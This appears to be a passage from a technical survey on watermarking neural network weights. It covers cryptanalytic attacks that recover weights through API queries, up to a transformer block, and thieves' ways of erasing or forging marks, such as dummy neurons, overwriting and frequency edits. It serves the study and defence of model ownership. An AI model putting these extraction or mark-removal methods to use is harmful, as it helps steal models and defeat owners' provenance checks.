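Their proof uses the bends. In a network with two inputs, the points where a first-layer unit switches on form a straight line. A second-layer unit's line may bend wherever it crosses a first-layer line, and lines from later layers may bend wherever they cross a line from any earlier layer. If the lines cross often enough, an observer who sees only the combined pattern can work out which lines belong to the first layer, remove that layer, and repeat the process on the next.

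The theorem guarantees only that one such network exists for each shape, although people sometimes cite it as showing that most networks qualify. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, show that for every shape with at least two inputs and two units in each hidden layer, there is a region of weight settings that the function determines up to the order and scaling of the hidden units. A network in such a region keeps this property when its weights change slightly, so these networks aren't isolated cases.

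But Grillo and Montúfar also construct other regions where, even though the network has no superfluous units, a thief could change the weights continuously, in ways beyond rescaling, without changing any of the model's answers. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, not to how many trained networks fall into each kind of region. *Flat oceans* (2026) lists complete results for only a few families, including networks with the smooth tanh curve and ReLU networks with a single hidden layer.

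### Recovering weights by queries

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) showed in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that the weights of some networks can be recovered from the function they compute in practice, not only in theory. They treated the network as a cipher whose secret key is the weights, and attacked it with chosen inputs.

The attack looks for bends with a second difference:

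D(x) = f(x + ½) + f(x − ½) − 2f(x).

This is zero on any straight stretch. In the small network, D(0) = 4.5 + 1.5 − 6 = 0. At the bends, D(1) = 8.5 + 4.5 − 12 = 1 and D(−1) = 1.5 + 0 − 0 = 1.5. Dividing these last two values by the step of ½ gives 2 and 3, the products a·w from above.

With many inputs, the attacker repeats the measurement at one bend in the direction of each input. This gives a·w₁, a·w₂ and so on, which have the same ratios as the unit's input weights, so the attacker knows the weights up to a common factor. The attacker needs a separate step to find the sign of that factor, because a bend looks the same whether the unit switches on or off there. After recovering the whole first layer, the attacker can compute its outputs and move on to the second.

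The largest network in the 2020 experiments recognised handwritten digits. It had 100,480 weights and one hidden layer of 128 units. Carlini and colleagues recovered it with about three million queries in under an hour. The copy's output was within 0.00000003 of the original's on every input.

The attack by Carlini and colleagues needed favourable conditions. They knew the network's architecture and could submit any list of numbers as an input. The service calculated in 64-bit arithmetic and returned the full numerical output. The network used only ReLUs, which they considered the one condition fundamental to the attack. They expected later work to relax the others.

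#### Deeper networks

Deep networks turned out to be harder to extract than some results suggested. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, reported an efficient attack on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that this experiment recovered the signs of the weights but assumed their absolute values were already known. The available method for finding the absolute values didn't work in layers that deep. They write that, in practice, no attack had efficiently extracted layers beyond the third hidden layer.

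Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues found two causes. Deep in a network, the attacker's equations often don't contain enough independent measurements to determine a unit's weights, and the attacker can mistake bends from later layers for bends from the layer under attack. After addressing both problems, they recovered digit and image classifiers with eight hidden layers of eight units each, using only queries. Recovering the digit classifier took about 300 million queries and less than two hours on a desktop processor.

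The attack reportedly recovered 99.7% of the weights that could affect an output. This figure overstates its success in the deeper layers, because nearly all of the network's weights are in the first layer, which connects 784 pixels to eight units and is the easiest to attack. In layers five to eight, it recovered between 85% and 93%. The missing weights matter for about a quarter of all inputs. On a network twice as wide, with sixteen units per layer, the attack stopped at layer seven.

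#### Labels, unknown architectures and rounding

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that recovers an equivalent ReLU network from labels alone. The attack searches for inputs on the boundary between two labels, where a tiny change flips the answer, and reconstructs the weights from the shape of that boundary.

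An attacker doesn't always have to know the architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied convolutional networks in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from a small patch of the image, so most of its recovered weights are zero, and the positions of the nonzero weights reveal the size and spacing of the filters. The method identified the architecture of every network they tested, whether it used full outputs or labels, with only a few extra queries.

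Defences exist but haven't held up well so far. Kurian and Aysu proposed training networks to resist these attacks, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents an attack on their proposal.

Until very recently, limited arithmetic precision looked like a firmer barrier. In November 2026, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* still described the efficient attacks as dependent on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on small or simple ReLU networks. It judged them inapplicable to its own targets, which were larger convolutional networks that compute in 16 bits. On December 3, Zheng and colleagues published a query attack that works in 16-bit arithmetic.

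#### Transformers

The attack targeted a transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times. Each block combines several attention heads with a small feed-forward network, and the largest version had 1,049,088 parameters. The attack first measures the combined effect of all the heads, then recovers the feed-forward network, separates the heads, and adjusts everything together to fit the recorded answers. It avoids relying on tiny differences between nearby inputs, which 16-bit rounding would obscure.

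At the largest size, the attack needed between 0.25 and 0.5 queries per parameter. Fewer queries than parameters are enough because each answer contains 256 numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic, the copy was accurate to about 15 decimal places. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the copy's outputs were off by at most 0.8%.

| Attack | Target | Parameters | Arithmetic | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
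| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Digit classifier with one hidden layer | 100,480 | 64-bit | About 3 million |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025 | Digit classifier with eight hidden layers | About 6,800 | 64-bit | About 300 million |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | One transformer block | About 1 million | 64-bit to 16-bit | 200,000 to 500,000 |

The block was synthetic and was not part of a larger model. The attackers knew its architecture and received its complete output vector. They could also feed it arbitrary vectors of numbers, whereas a language model's user can send only tokens from a fixed list and can't make small changes to them. The block ignored the order of all its inputs except the last, which no useful language model does. Zheng and colleagues mention a concurrent attack by Lin and colleagues on small synthetic transformers with several layers. That attack needs the final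 output at every position, and its experiments use 128-bit arithmetic.

For the simplest kind of attention, there is a proof as well as an experiment showing that queries can recover the weights. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) considers a single head that takes vectors of d numbers and returns one number. If the attacker sends only one vector, all the attention goes to it, so d such queries are enough to find the weights the head applies to the vector's entries. With two vectors, the answer is a mixture of two values the attacker can now calculate. The proportions of the mixture give one linear equation in the head's remaining weights, and d² such queries give enough equations to solve for them. For d = 256, the total is d² + d = 65,792 queries.

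This guarantee fails with several heads, because different sets of weights can give exactly the same answers even when the usual rewrites can't turn one set into the other. For instance, if two heads distribute their attention identically, the answers depend only on the sum of their contributions. Bhattamishra and colleagues discuss extra conditions that would remove the ambiguity.

Bhattamishra and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Carlini and others recovered limited information about a production language model, including its width and embedding matrices. The last layer of such a model is unusually exposed because it multiplies a hidden vector h by a matrix W to get a score for every token. All the score vectors the model can produce therefore lie in the space spanned by the columns of W. Someone who collects enough complete score vectors can measure the dimension of that space, which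 is normally the model's width.

They still don't get W itself, because

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

for any invertible matrix G. A mark that the owner reads from individual entries of W would come out scrambled even here. A mark in the space that the columns span would survive.

### Impossible or infeasible

Whether an owner can ever read a parameter watermark through an API depends on the mark. If the weights can be rewritten to change the bits without changing the model's function, reading the bits through queries is logically impossible. This applies to the bit in the small network and to Uchida's mark, since rescaling the filters changes their average. An owner could still assume that the thief left the file alone, but queries could never confirm that.

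If a mark depends only on what rewrites leave unchanged, and the function determines the weights up to those rewrites, then the answers contain the mark. An owner could extract it now from a ReLU network with one hidden layer and full numerical outputs, but extracting it from a large language model is infeasible. The largest complete recovery in the table has a million parameters in one block, while large language models have billions in dozens of blocks. Even if half a query per parameter were enough at that scale, ten billion parameters would take five billion queries, and nobody has shown that the method works at that depth with any number of queries. An API that returns only text would make extraction harder still.

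This barrier has weakened, however. The attacks needed 64-bit arithmetic in 2020, but in December 2026 one worked with 16-bit arithmetic. It would be unwise to assume, when designing a scheme for the 2030s, that neither owners nor thieves will ever be able to recover weights through an API.

An owner can still read a mark like Uchida's from a partial recovery if the recovered weights match the original file up to order and scale. The owner matches each recovered unit to its original, undoes the reordering and rescaling, and applies the key. The rule for matching units should be fixed before the owner looks at the bits, because the freedom to choose among 10⁸⁹ orderings could produce a false match. By that stage, though, a million matching weights have already shown that one model is a copy of the other, so the mark is needed only to show who owned the original.

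### The limit on what training can pass on

Model extraction rarely recovers a network exactly. Usually the new network only imitates the original's answers, but the owner might still obtain the new network's weights and look for the mark there. Information theory is relevant to the owner's chances of finding it.

Four things follow one another in a chain:

message M → owner's weights W → answers A → extracted weights E.

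Each is made from the one before it and from things unrelated to the message, such as the thief's choice of inputs and the new network's random starting values. The thief may choose later inputs based on earlier answers, but even then the message can influence E only through A.

The mutual information I(M; E) measures, in bits, how much somebody's uncertainty about M shrinks when they learn E. If E is no help at all, it is 0. If E settles a random 256-bit message completely, it is 256. The data processing inequality says that

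I(M; E) ≤ I(M; A),

so the extracted weights hold no more information about the message than the answers did.

The proof is short. What A and E together reveal about M can be split up in two ways:

I(M; A) + I(M; E | A) = I(M; E) + I(M; A | E).

The vertical bar means "for somebody who already knows". The second term on the left is zero because, once the answers are known, everything else that goes into E is unrelated to M. The last term on the right can't be negative. Dropping both terms leaves the inequality. Anybody who has the answers can train an extracted network from them, so anything they could learn about M from that network was already available from the answers. Holding the secret key doesn't change this, since the same proof applies for each possible key.

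In the small network, suppose the owner writes the bit by choosing between 3·relu(x + 1) and 0.75·relu(4x + 4). The answers are the same either way, so I(M; A) is exactly 0, and I(M; E) must be 0 too. No training method can carry this bit into a new network, however many answers the thief collects, so the owner couldn't recover it even from the extracted weights.

If the limit on information about the mark is above zero, the extracted weights can still contain a usable trace of it. Suppose the answers let someone with the key guess each bit of a 256-bit mark correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. That amounts to 0.029 bits of information per bit of the mark, or about 7.4 bits in total, but a 60% match on 256 bits is more than three standard deviations above chance. Under the inequality, the extracted weights could match the mark equally well, but no better.

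For marks of Uchida's kind, the upper bound is hard to determine. Training with a different message produces different weights, which almost certainly compute a slightly different function. So the answers depend on the message and might in principle determine it. Someone with the owner's data, code and random seed could train a network for every possible message and see which one reproduces the recorded answers. For a 256-bit mark, that would take 2²⁵⁶ training runs. Mutual information doesn't depend on how much computation it takes to recover the message, so the inequality alone doesn't prove that extraction destroys Uchida's mark.

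### Where the mark gets lost

The explanation in *MEA-Defender*, that the extracted model has different parameters or a different architecture, runs together several problems that have different remedies.

**The answers may carry almost nothing of the mark.** The fidelity requirement makes this more likely. A marked network and an unmarked one disagree on some inputs, but so do two unmarked networks trained from different random seeds, and the thief's training cannot separate the two kinds of difference. If the service returns only labels, the thief never sees most of these differences.

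If the answers carry no information about the message or the key, the extracted weights are no more related to the key than those of an unrelated model. The bit error rate is then about one half, and no better method of reading the weights can lower it.

**The new weights may be arranged differently.** Suppose the thief's training is so successful that the new network computes exactly the owner's function. It started from its own random weights, and nothing in the answers tells it which unit should come first or how large each scale should be. In the small network, training might end at

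0.5·relu(6x + 6) + 4·relu(0.5x − 0.5),

which gives the same answer as the original for every x. The input weights are 6 and 0.5, and the bit reads 1. That is luck: with the two units in the opposite order it would read 0. Here the answers did pass on everything about the function, and the owner's rule still returns noise, because it depends on the arrangement.

The owner could address this problem by matching the new network's units to those of the original before applying the key, or by using a mark that doesn't depend on the units' order and scale. Both remedies require the new network to closely resemble the original, unit for unit. Ordinary extraction doesn't guarantee this resemblance, because it only matches the original's answers on the thief's inputs.

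The owner's key may not fit the thief's network. Uchida's key had 576 columns, for a layer with 64 input channels. If the thief's layer has 48 input channels, the averaged filter has only 432 entries and can't be multiplied by the key. The new network may also have no corresponding layer, and a thief who wants a cheap product has good reason to choose a smaller design. The owner could trim the key or try it on every layer, but each extra attempt raises the threshold for a convincing match.

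A watermark that leaves every answer unchanged cannot transfer to a model trained on those answers. There is good reason to expect that a watermark written into the weights by training won't transfer either, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

### What the limit leaves open

The inequality does not rule out a mark that shows in the answers. A label chosen from ten categories can carry up to 3.3 bits, so 78 labels could in principle hold a 256-bit message. Whether the thief's network learns the mark depends on which inputs the thief sends. MEA-Defender observes that extraction makes the new network agree with the old one on inputs like the thief's own, and that a trained response to a secret logo affects none of those. MEA-Defender therefore builds its secret inputs from parts of ordinary ones.

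Recovering weights by queries is also an exception. The answers then determine the weights up to order and scale, so the thief unknowingly copies any watermark that doesn't depend on order or scale.

The chain itself breaks if the thief doesn't start from unrelated weights. Developers often begin with a published model and train it further. Write S for the starting weights. The extracted weights now depend on both A and S, and the limit becomes

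I(M; E) ≤ I(M; A, S).

If S is an earlier release of the owner's model that already contains the mark, S alone may carry the entire message. In that case the limit has no effect, and what matters is whether the mark survives further training, as with a copied file.

In a subtler case, the owner and the thief both start from the same unmarked public model. S by itself then contains no information about the message. But the two networks have the same shape, so the key fits. Their units also begin in the same order and at the same scale, and moderate training may leave that arrangement largely intact. Only the first of the three problems is certain to remain, because the mark still has to pass through the answers. Experiments with shared starting weights can test how much of the mark gets through.

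## Experiments on copied weights that have been altered

A thief who expects the owner to inspect the weight file will try to alter the weights enough to destroy the watermark without ruining the model. Experiments on altered weights measure how useful a watermark is when the owner can read the weights. Even good results don't apply to a suspect model that the owner can only query.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and a second mark

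Uchida and colleagues ran the first tests on their small image classifier, with a 256-bit mark in the layer whose averaged filter w has 576 entries. They trained a marked network and then continued training without the loss term that embeds the mark. In one run, they used CIFAR-10 for both rounds of training. In the other, they trained first on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, and then on CIFAR-10. Every bit survived in both runs. The penalty for wrong bits roughly doubled in the first run and rose by a factor of 2.6 in the second, so the projections had drifted towards zero without crossing it.

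Uchida and colleagues tested pruning by setting the smallest weights in the marked layer to zero. All 256 bits were still correct after they removed 65% of the weights, and two were wrong after 80%. The mark held up well because the smallest weights contribute least to the projections. Compression methods of the time removed between 16% and 78% of the weights in convolutional layers, so the test covered a realistic range, but it did not measure the pruned network's accuracy. Shetty writes that pruning has proven effective at removing marks from parameters. Uchida's figures fit better with the judgment of Yan and colleagues that complete removal takes so much pruning that the thief is left with a poor model.

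A thief can also turn the owner's technique against the owner, by choosing a new key and training a second mark into the same layer. In preliminary experiments, Uchida and colleagues found that a second 256-bit mark damaged the first to very different degrees:

| Entries in w | Wrong bits in the first mark |
|---|---|
| 576 | 30.9% |
| 1,152 | 8.6% |
| 2,304 | 0.4% |

A likely explanation is the overlap between the two marks' key rows. The second mark changes w only along its own 256 key rows. In the smallest layer, those rows span 256 of 576 dimensions (44%), so a large part of each of the owner's key rows lies in directions that the new mark changes. In the largest layer, they span 11% of the dimensions.

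Even the worst of these results, an error rate of 30.9%, leaves the owner with good evidence. At that rate, 177 of 256 bits still match, which would happen with an unrelated model less than once in a billion tries.

Uchida and colleagues also suggested, without testing it, that changing a trained network's shape might make the mark impossible to detect. Methods already existed for making such a change while preserving the network's function exactly.

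### Dummy neurons

Yan and colleagues tested this threat in 2023 on nine published white-box schemes. Five, including Uchida's, put the mark in the weights. Two, DeepSigns and the captioning scheme of Lim and colleagues, read activations. The other two use "passports", secret inputs from which the owner computes the settings of special layers. The marked networks included image classifiers, an image generator and a captioning model.

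The attack inserts dummy neurons into every layer, rescales them and shuffles them among the real ones. It can also enlarge the filters, for example by surrounding a 3 × 3 grid of weights with zeros. The thief doesn't need training data, retraining or knowledge of the mark. The classifier with Uchida's mark scored 91.55% both before and after the attack, and the other eight networks' performance was also exactly the same.

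Fine-tuning and pruning change the function a model computes, so a thief who pushes them far enough to erase a watermark usually damages the model as well. A function-preserving rewrite leaves the model's answers unchanged, so the thief can scramble the weights as thoroughly as they like without losing accuracy.

The schemes failed because they locate weights by position. For example, adding dummy neurons just before the layer marked by Uchida's scheme gives that layer extra input channels, so the key no longer matches its dimensions. Eight of the nine schemes failed because of this kind of mismatch. The ninth, Greedy Residuals, builds its mark from the largest values in a layer and could still run, but it misread 57.57% of the bits.

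An owner could easily fix a size mismatch, so Yan and colleagues added a step that discards the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer has its expected size, but this rarely helped. Uchida's mark was unreadable even when dummy neurons made up less than 5% of the total. DeepSigns misread 47.59% of its bits in one test, and the captioning scheme misread more than half. One passport scheme that had stored the phrase "this is my signature" returned random symbols instead.

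Therefore, none of the nine marks could be read with its published procedure. One of them, which stores a QR code in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights in a pruned network, may be recoverable with the patch. Yan and colleagues state that it would hold up if its designers handled the size mismatch, but their evidence is mixed, because the mark still failed after they tried a different way of removing the dummies.

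### Putting the neurons back

That other method assumes the owner knows how the attack works. Dummy neurons made by splitting a neuron, or added as a group whose outputs cancel, have incoming weights proportional to one another. The owner can go through the network from the first layer to the last, merge such neurons, and delete any whose combined outgoing weights are zero. In the experiments this removed every dummy, but all nine watermarks still failed because, according to Yan and colleagues, the owner had no way to undo the rescaling. An owner who also has the original file can compare the two networks neuron by neuron and recover the neurons' original order and scale.

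Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, had already proposed realignment, which returns shuffled neurons to the order they had when the owner wrote the mark. The *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* does something similar for language models. Before reading the mark, the owner restores the order of the embedding layer, which holds a vector for each token, by matching each weight to the most similar original. The owner then repeats the reading with randomly shuffled versions of the mark to measure directly what chance would produce, and checks whether the real mark stands out.

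*MeMark* tests a combined attack on a watermarked spiking network. The attack shuffles the network's channels, which changes the outputs by at most 0.0000029, and then either fine-tunes the network or prunes up to 90% of it. To recover the watermark, the method matches the channels to those of a saved copy by comparing their responses, then realigns the key to match. At most 3.1% of the watermark's bits are then wrong. The matching doesn't use the secret message, so it can't search for an ordering that happens to produce that message. Spiking networks are easier to protect in one respect, because rescaling a layer changes when its neurons fire and so alters the outputs.

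*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents CANON, the most ambitious repair so far. CANON runs a set of test inputs through the suspect network and records which channels respond to each. Channels that respond to the same inputs, in constant proportion, are probably copies. CANON deletes a group of copies if their effects cancel out in every later layer that uses them, and otherwise merges the group into one channel. It then adjusts those layers to fit. The whole repair usually takes less than a minute.

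Jiang and colleagues applied the attack to the same nine schemes on four convolutional networks, adding 20% dummy channels to each layer along with shuffling and rescaling. They report that CANON restored every mark to its original reading, but this required matching the repaired weights to a clean copy of the owner's model. Without that match, Uchida's mark on ResNet-18, one of the four networks, agreed with the signature on 43% to 60% of its bits, no better than before the repair. Only RIGA, which reads weights with a small trained network instead of a fixed matrix, did well without the clean copy, at 90% to 99%. Jiang and colleagues present CANON as not requiring the original model, but although it can remove the dummy channels without one, most of the marks still can't be read.

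Owners normally keep their own models, so needing the original is not much of a burden. However, a close match between the channels already proves copying, even without the watermark.

The tests were also fairly easy, since all the networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST, one of the simplest image datasets. The attack left accuracy unchanged, so the dummies were still near-perfect copies when CANON was applied. If the thief trained the padded network a little further, the copies could become less alike and harder to recognise. CANON also doesn't carry its corrections through attention layers, so the results can't simply be extended to language models.

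### Forged keys and stronger overwriting

Instead of erasing a claim, a thief may try to forge one by finding a key that fits weights somebody else has already trained. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2025) freeze the model's weights, choose a false message, and train the key until it produces that message, rather than flipping the signs of key rows. This is easy because the forger can set every number in the key, and a key for 256 bits and 576 averaged weights has 147,456 of them. On Uchida's scheme, the forged keys matched every bit.

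Their own scheme, NeuralMark, takes away that freedom with a cryptographic hash, a function whose output changes unpredictably when any part of its input changes. The owner draws a random key K and must use

b = H(K)

as the message. A forger who flips one row of the key to correct one bit gets a new b, and about half of the 256 target bits change. Training the key doesn't work either, because the hash gives no hint about which direction to move in. The forger can only guess keys one after another. NeuralMark accepts a claim only if at least 226 of 256 bits match, and a guessed key passes with a probability below one in 10³⁷.

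In the forgery test, false marks matched about 49% of the bits. Yao and colleagues used ten random marks for each model, so the test only confirms the match rate expected by chance; it wasn't a search for weaknesses. The argument that NeuralMark resists forgery depends on the hash.

The same message, b, also determines which weights carry the mark. The owner writes b repeatedly along the list of weights in a layer and keeps only the weights that fall under a 1. With 16 weights, an owner with the message 1010 and a thief with 0110 each keep eight, and they share four of them. If each filters again with their own message, each has four left and they share none. The experiments on image classifiers used four rounds of filtering, which leave about one weight in sixteen. A thief who writes a second mark with a different key therefore mostly changes weights that the owner isn't using. NeuralMark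 then averages the remaining weights in groups and applies the key much as Uchida's scheme does.

Yao and colleagues compared four watermarking schemes on ResNet-18. In the overwriting test, the thief retrained a CIFAR-100 classifier for CIFAR-10 while embedding a second watermark, which was given 1,000 times the weight the owner had given the first.

| Scheme | Bits matched by a forged key | Bits of the owner's mark left after overwriting |
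|---|---|---|
| Uchida's | 100% | 53.9% |
| Greedy Residuals | 50.7% | 49.6% |
| A scheme that adds noise and takes a vote | 100% | 59.4% |
| NeuralMark | 48.6% | 100% |

The overwritten classifiers still worked well. A determined thief can therefore strengthen the second mark and damage the first more than Uchida and colleagues found in their larger layers, where the damage was mild.

Ordinary fine-tuning left all of NeuralMark's bits intact in eight tests on ResNet-18 and AlexNet, an older image classifier, while Uchida's scheme kept between 92% and 100% of its bits. At ten times the ordinary learning rate, NeuralMark kept 92.2% of its bits, and the classifier lost about two percentage points of accuracy. At a hundred times the rate, the mark dropped below its threshold, but the model also became much less accurate. In the harder transfer, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from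 about 72% to 52%.

The threshold of 226 bits suits a claimant who can't prove when they chose the key, because they could have tried many keys until one matched. It is needlessly strict for an owner who can prove the date, since it would reject a 70% match, which is more than six standard deviations above chance.

Yao and colleagues embedded NeuralMark in 13 kinds of network, including two sizes of the language model GPT-2, with little effect on performance, but they attacked only AlexNet and ResNet-18. Their threat model also leaves out shuffled and dummy neurons, which is a serious gap because NeuralMark's filter selects weights by position. If a thief shuffles the marked layer, the 1s in that filter line up with different weights. Uchida's averaging at least protects against reordering the layer's convolutional filters, a protection NeuralMark lacks.

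### A mark that training leaves alone

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, looked for something in the weights that fine-tuning provably can't change. Consider a filter with three weights that slides along an input whose values are all the same. Every weight is multiplied by the same number at every position, so a training step changes all three by the same amount. For example, (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) might become (0.2, −0.5, −0.2). The differences between neighbours are still 0.7 and −0.3, so a mark written in those differences survives any number of steps.

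The proof expresses this through frequencies. A Fourier transform describes a filter as a sum of waves, and for three weights one of its components is

F = w₁ + w₂ω + w₃ω², where ω = e^(2πi/3).

If each weight changes by g, then F changes by g(1 + ω + ω²), which is zero. Tang and colleagues prove the same result for square filters with many channels.

The result holds only approximately for real inputs, which vary from place to place. The owner therefore attaches a side module to the network. This module smooths its input, leaving only the slowest variations, and then applies the marked filters. To test a suspect model, the owner pairs its filters with the originals and counts how many marked components still point in almost the same direction.

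Tang and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned each for CIFAR-10 and for Caltech-101. The detection rate was 100% in all four cases. In tests on AlexNet, it was also 100% after they multiplied the module's weights by 10 or 100, and after they shuffled its filters.

A thief can overwrite the mark for the same reason that it survives training. With a constant input c, the three-weight filter outputs c(w₁ + w₂ + w₃), which depends only on the sum of the weights. The differences between the weights have no effect on the answers, so training leaves them unchanged and a thief can replace them without changing the answers. When Tang and colleagues overwrote the module in networks without further protection, accuracy stayed the same to the second decimal place in all eight combinations of network and data.

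The remedy is an extra training term that teaches the network to put every picture into a meaningless additional category if someone alters the module. With this term, overwriting reduced AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.28% to 43.55%, and ResNet-18's from 92.17% to 72.26%. The protection can also lower accuracy for the owner. On Caltech-256, another image dataset, the protected ResNet-18 scored 50.33%, against 54.61% for an unmarked one. A thief might also cut out the whole module and briefly retrain the rest, which differs from the overwriting in these experiments.

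### Removing a mark by frequency

*Rethinking Removal Attack and Fingerprinting Defense for Model Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, at the 2025 IJCAI conference on artificial intelligence) describes an attack that alters the high-frequency part of a model's weights. The thief applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block of weights as a sum of slow and fast waves. The thief then sets the amplitudes of the fastest third to a fixed value and transforms the block back. The attack needs no data or training, and it slightly changes weights throughout the block.

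The method works because a network depends far more on the slow waves than on the fast ones. In an AlexNet with 88.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10, setting the slowest third to 1 reduced accuracy to 10.43%, about the same as guessing. Setting the fastest third to 1 reduced it only to 87.61%.

Against an AlexNet with Uchida's mark, the attack lowered the recognition rate from 100% to 69.14% and accuracy from 83.09% to 82.21%. Zhang and colleagues count this as a defeat for the watermark. But 69.14% corresponds to 177 of 256 bits, the same number that still matched after the worst overwriting in the 2017 experiments. If the rate counts the bits of a 256-bit mark, chance would produce this many matches less than once in a billion tries, so the attack damaged the mark without removing it, and an owner with a dated key could still use it as evidence.

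The attack damaged fingerprints more. Matches fell to between 39% and 52% for three methods that identify a model by its decision boundaries, and to 47% for one based on the weights of the early layers. Zhang and colleagues propose a fingerprint that uses only the low and middle frequencies of an early layer's weights, which the owner registers with a trusted third party. It still matched perfectly after the attack, and by at least 97% after pruning and fine-tuning. To push the match below 50%, a thief who knew the method had to alter 40% of the frequency coefficients, which reduced the model's accuracy to 31.69%.

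The evidence for the attack covers only one parameter watermark on one network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is of limited use when weights lack a spatial or sequential structure. They compared independently trained models in only two cases, with similarities of 6.27% and 2.51%, so the risk of accusing an innocent developer is poorly measured. The attack should still worry anyone who relies on the mark of Tang and colleagues, because differences between neighbouring weights belong largely to the fast waves, which a thief can overwrite without knowing a mark is there.

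## Experiments on models trained from another model's answers

To test the transfer claim directly, an owner would watermark a network's weights, train a fresh network of the same design on its answers, apply the key to the new weights and count the matching bits. If only about half the bits matched, the watermark had not transferred. Few researchers have published this result. Papers cited for or against the claim often test a related question, because the student (the network trained on the answers) has a different architecture from the teacher (the network that gave them) or starts out as a copy of it.

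### Zeros that nobody measured

In 2019, Yang and colleagues studied how distillation affects five kinds of watermark. Four stored messages in the weights, using their least significant bits, their signs, their correlation with a secret list, and Uchida's secret projections. The fifth was a trigger set of 1,000 computer-generated images with random labels. The owner's networks, which served as teachers, classified MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. The students were smaller. For MNIST, the teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units and the student had two of 800. The students trained on data the teachers had never seen, and learned from both the true labels and the teacher's probabilities.

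To put all the marks on one scale, Yang and colleagues took the share A of correctly read symbols and rescaled it so that guessing scores zero:

score = max((A − 1/c)/(1 − 1/c), 0).

Here c is the number of values a symbol can take, which is two for a bit and ten for a label. A mark with 90% of its bits right scores 0.8, and one with half right scores 0.

In the summary table, all four weight marks score 0 after distillation. Yang and colleagues inferred these scores without reading any bits from a student model. They ran the distillation test only on marks in the answers, reasoning that distillation discards all the parameters that held the other marks. The inference is reasonable, since a key made for 1,200 units doesn't fit a layer of 800. The table's other scores for weight marks were measured. For example, Uchida's mark scored 0.80 both before and after the MNIST network was fine-tuned.

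Yang and colleagues tested both teachers and students on the trigger set. The MNIST teacher gave the chosen label for all 1,000 images. Its students scored between 0.032 and 0.037, which means about 130 correct labels where guessing would give 100. That is three standard deviations above chance, so a faint trace of the watermark may have passed to the students. This result would be poor evidence in a dispute, because students of an unmarked teacher got about 117 right. On CIFAR-10 the scores ranged from 0 to 0.032.

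### Retraining from scratch

*SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) came much closer to the direct test. It systematically compared eleven watermarking schemes for image classifiers, three of which (Uchida's, DeepMarks and DeepSigns) need white-box verification. The owner's models were a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

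An attack succeeded if the thief's model lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy and its mark fell below a threshold. Lukas and colleagues set each threshold by reading random keys from unmarked networks, so that an innocent model would exceed it about one time in twenty. For Uchida's mark, the threshold was 58 of 100 bits. Thresholds this lenient are far too weak to support an accusation of theft, but they are suitable for checking whether any trace of a mark survives.

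The three white-box schemes fared identically:

| Attack | How the thief's model starts | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Random weights, owner's architecture | Mark lost | Mark lost |
| Cross-architecture retraining | Random weights, different architecture | Mark lost | Mark lost |
| Transfer learning | Weights already trained on another task | Mark lost | Mark lost |
| Knockoff Nets | Random weights, unrelated photographs as queries | Mark lost | Attack failed |

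Retraining is the most informative attack here. The thief trained a network with the same architecture as the owner's on the full probabilities from the owner's model, so the watermark key fitted the new network and the answers gave as much information as an ordinary API could provide. The marks still fell below the detection threshold. Nagai and colleagues had also found their mark gone after distillation, and *MeMark*'s activation mark did not pass to a student model trained from scratch.

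The cross-architecture result is weaker evidence. Lukas and colleagues used a DenseNet-121, whose layers have different shapes, and write that reading such a mark "is not defined for a different model architecture". Their table counts this as a lost mark. In practice, the owner can't use the key, just as if the mark had been erased. But because the mark is unreadable by definition, the result doesn't show whether the new weights contain a trace of the message.

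On ImageNet, the table lists the white-box schemes as surviving Knockoff Nets, probably because the attack failed against every scheme. Lukas and colleagues report that they couldn't train an accurate copy that way, and an inaccurate copy doesn't count as a successful attack. The table has no row for distillation; Lukas and colleagues say only that it gave results similar to transfer learning but took longer.

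A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how many bits matched, so an extracted model with 56 of 100 bits right would fail just like one with 50. The reading procedure that Lukas and colleagues describe doesn't first match the extracted model's units to the original's. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between the theory's two explanations, that the answers never carried the message or that the extracted model learned an equivalent function with its units arranged differently. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to align the units before reading the message and repeat the test with enough keys to detect a match rate slightly above one half.

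In the same study, plain retraining removed Uchida's mark without any knowledge of it. Of the attacks that altered a copy of the owner's weights, only weight shifting removed the mark, and Lukas and colleagues had designed it for that purpose. It moves every filter in a layer away from the layer's average filter, which is where the mark sits, and then fine-tunes the network to restore its accuracy.

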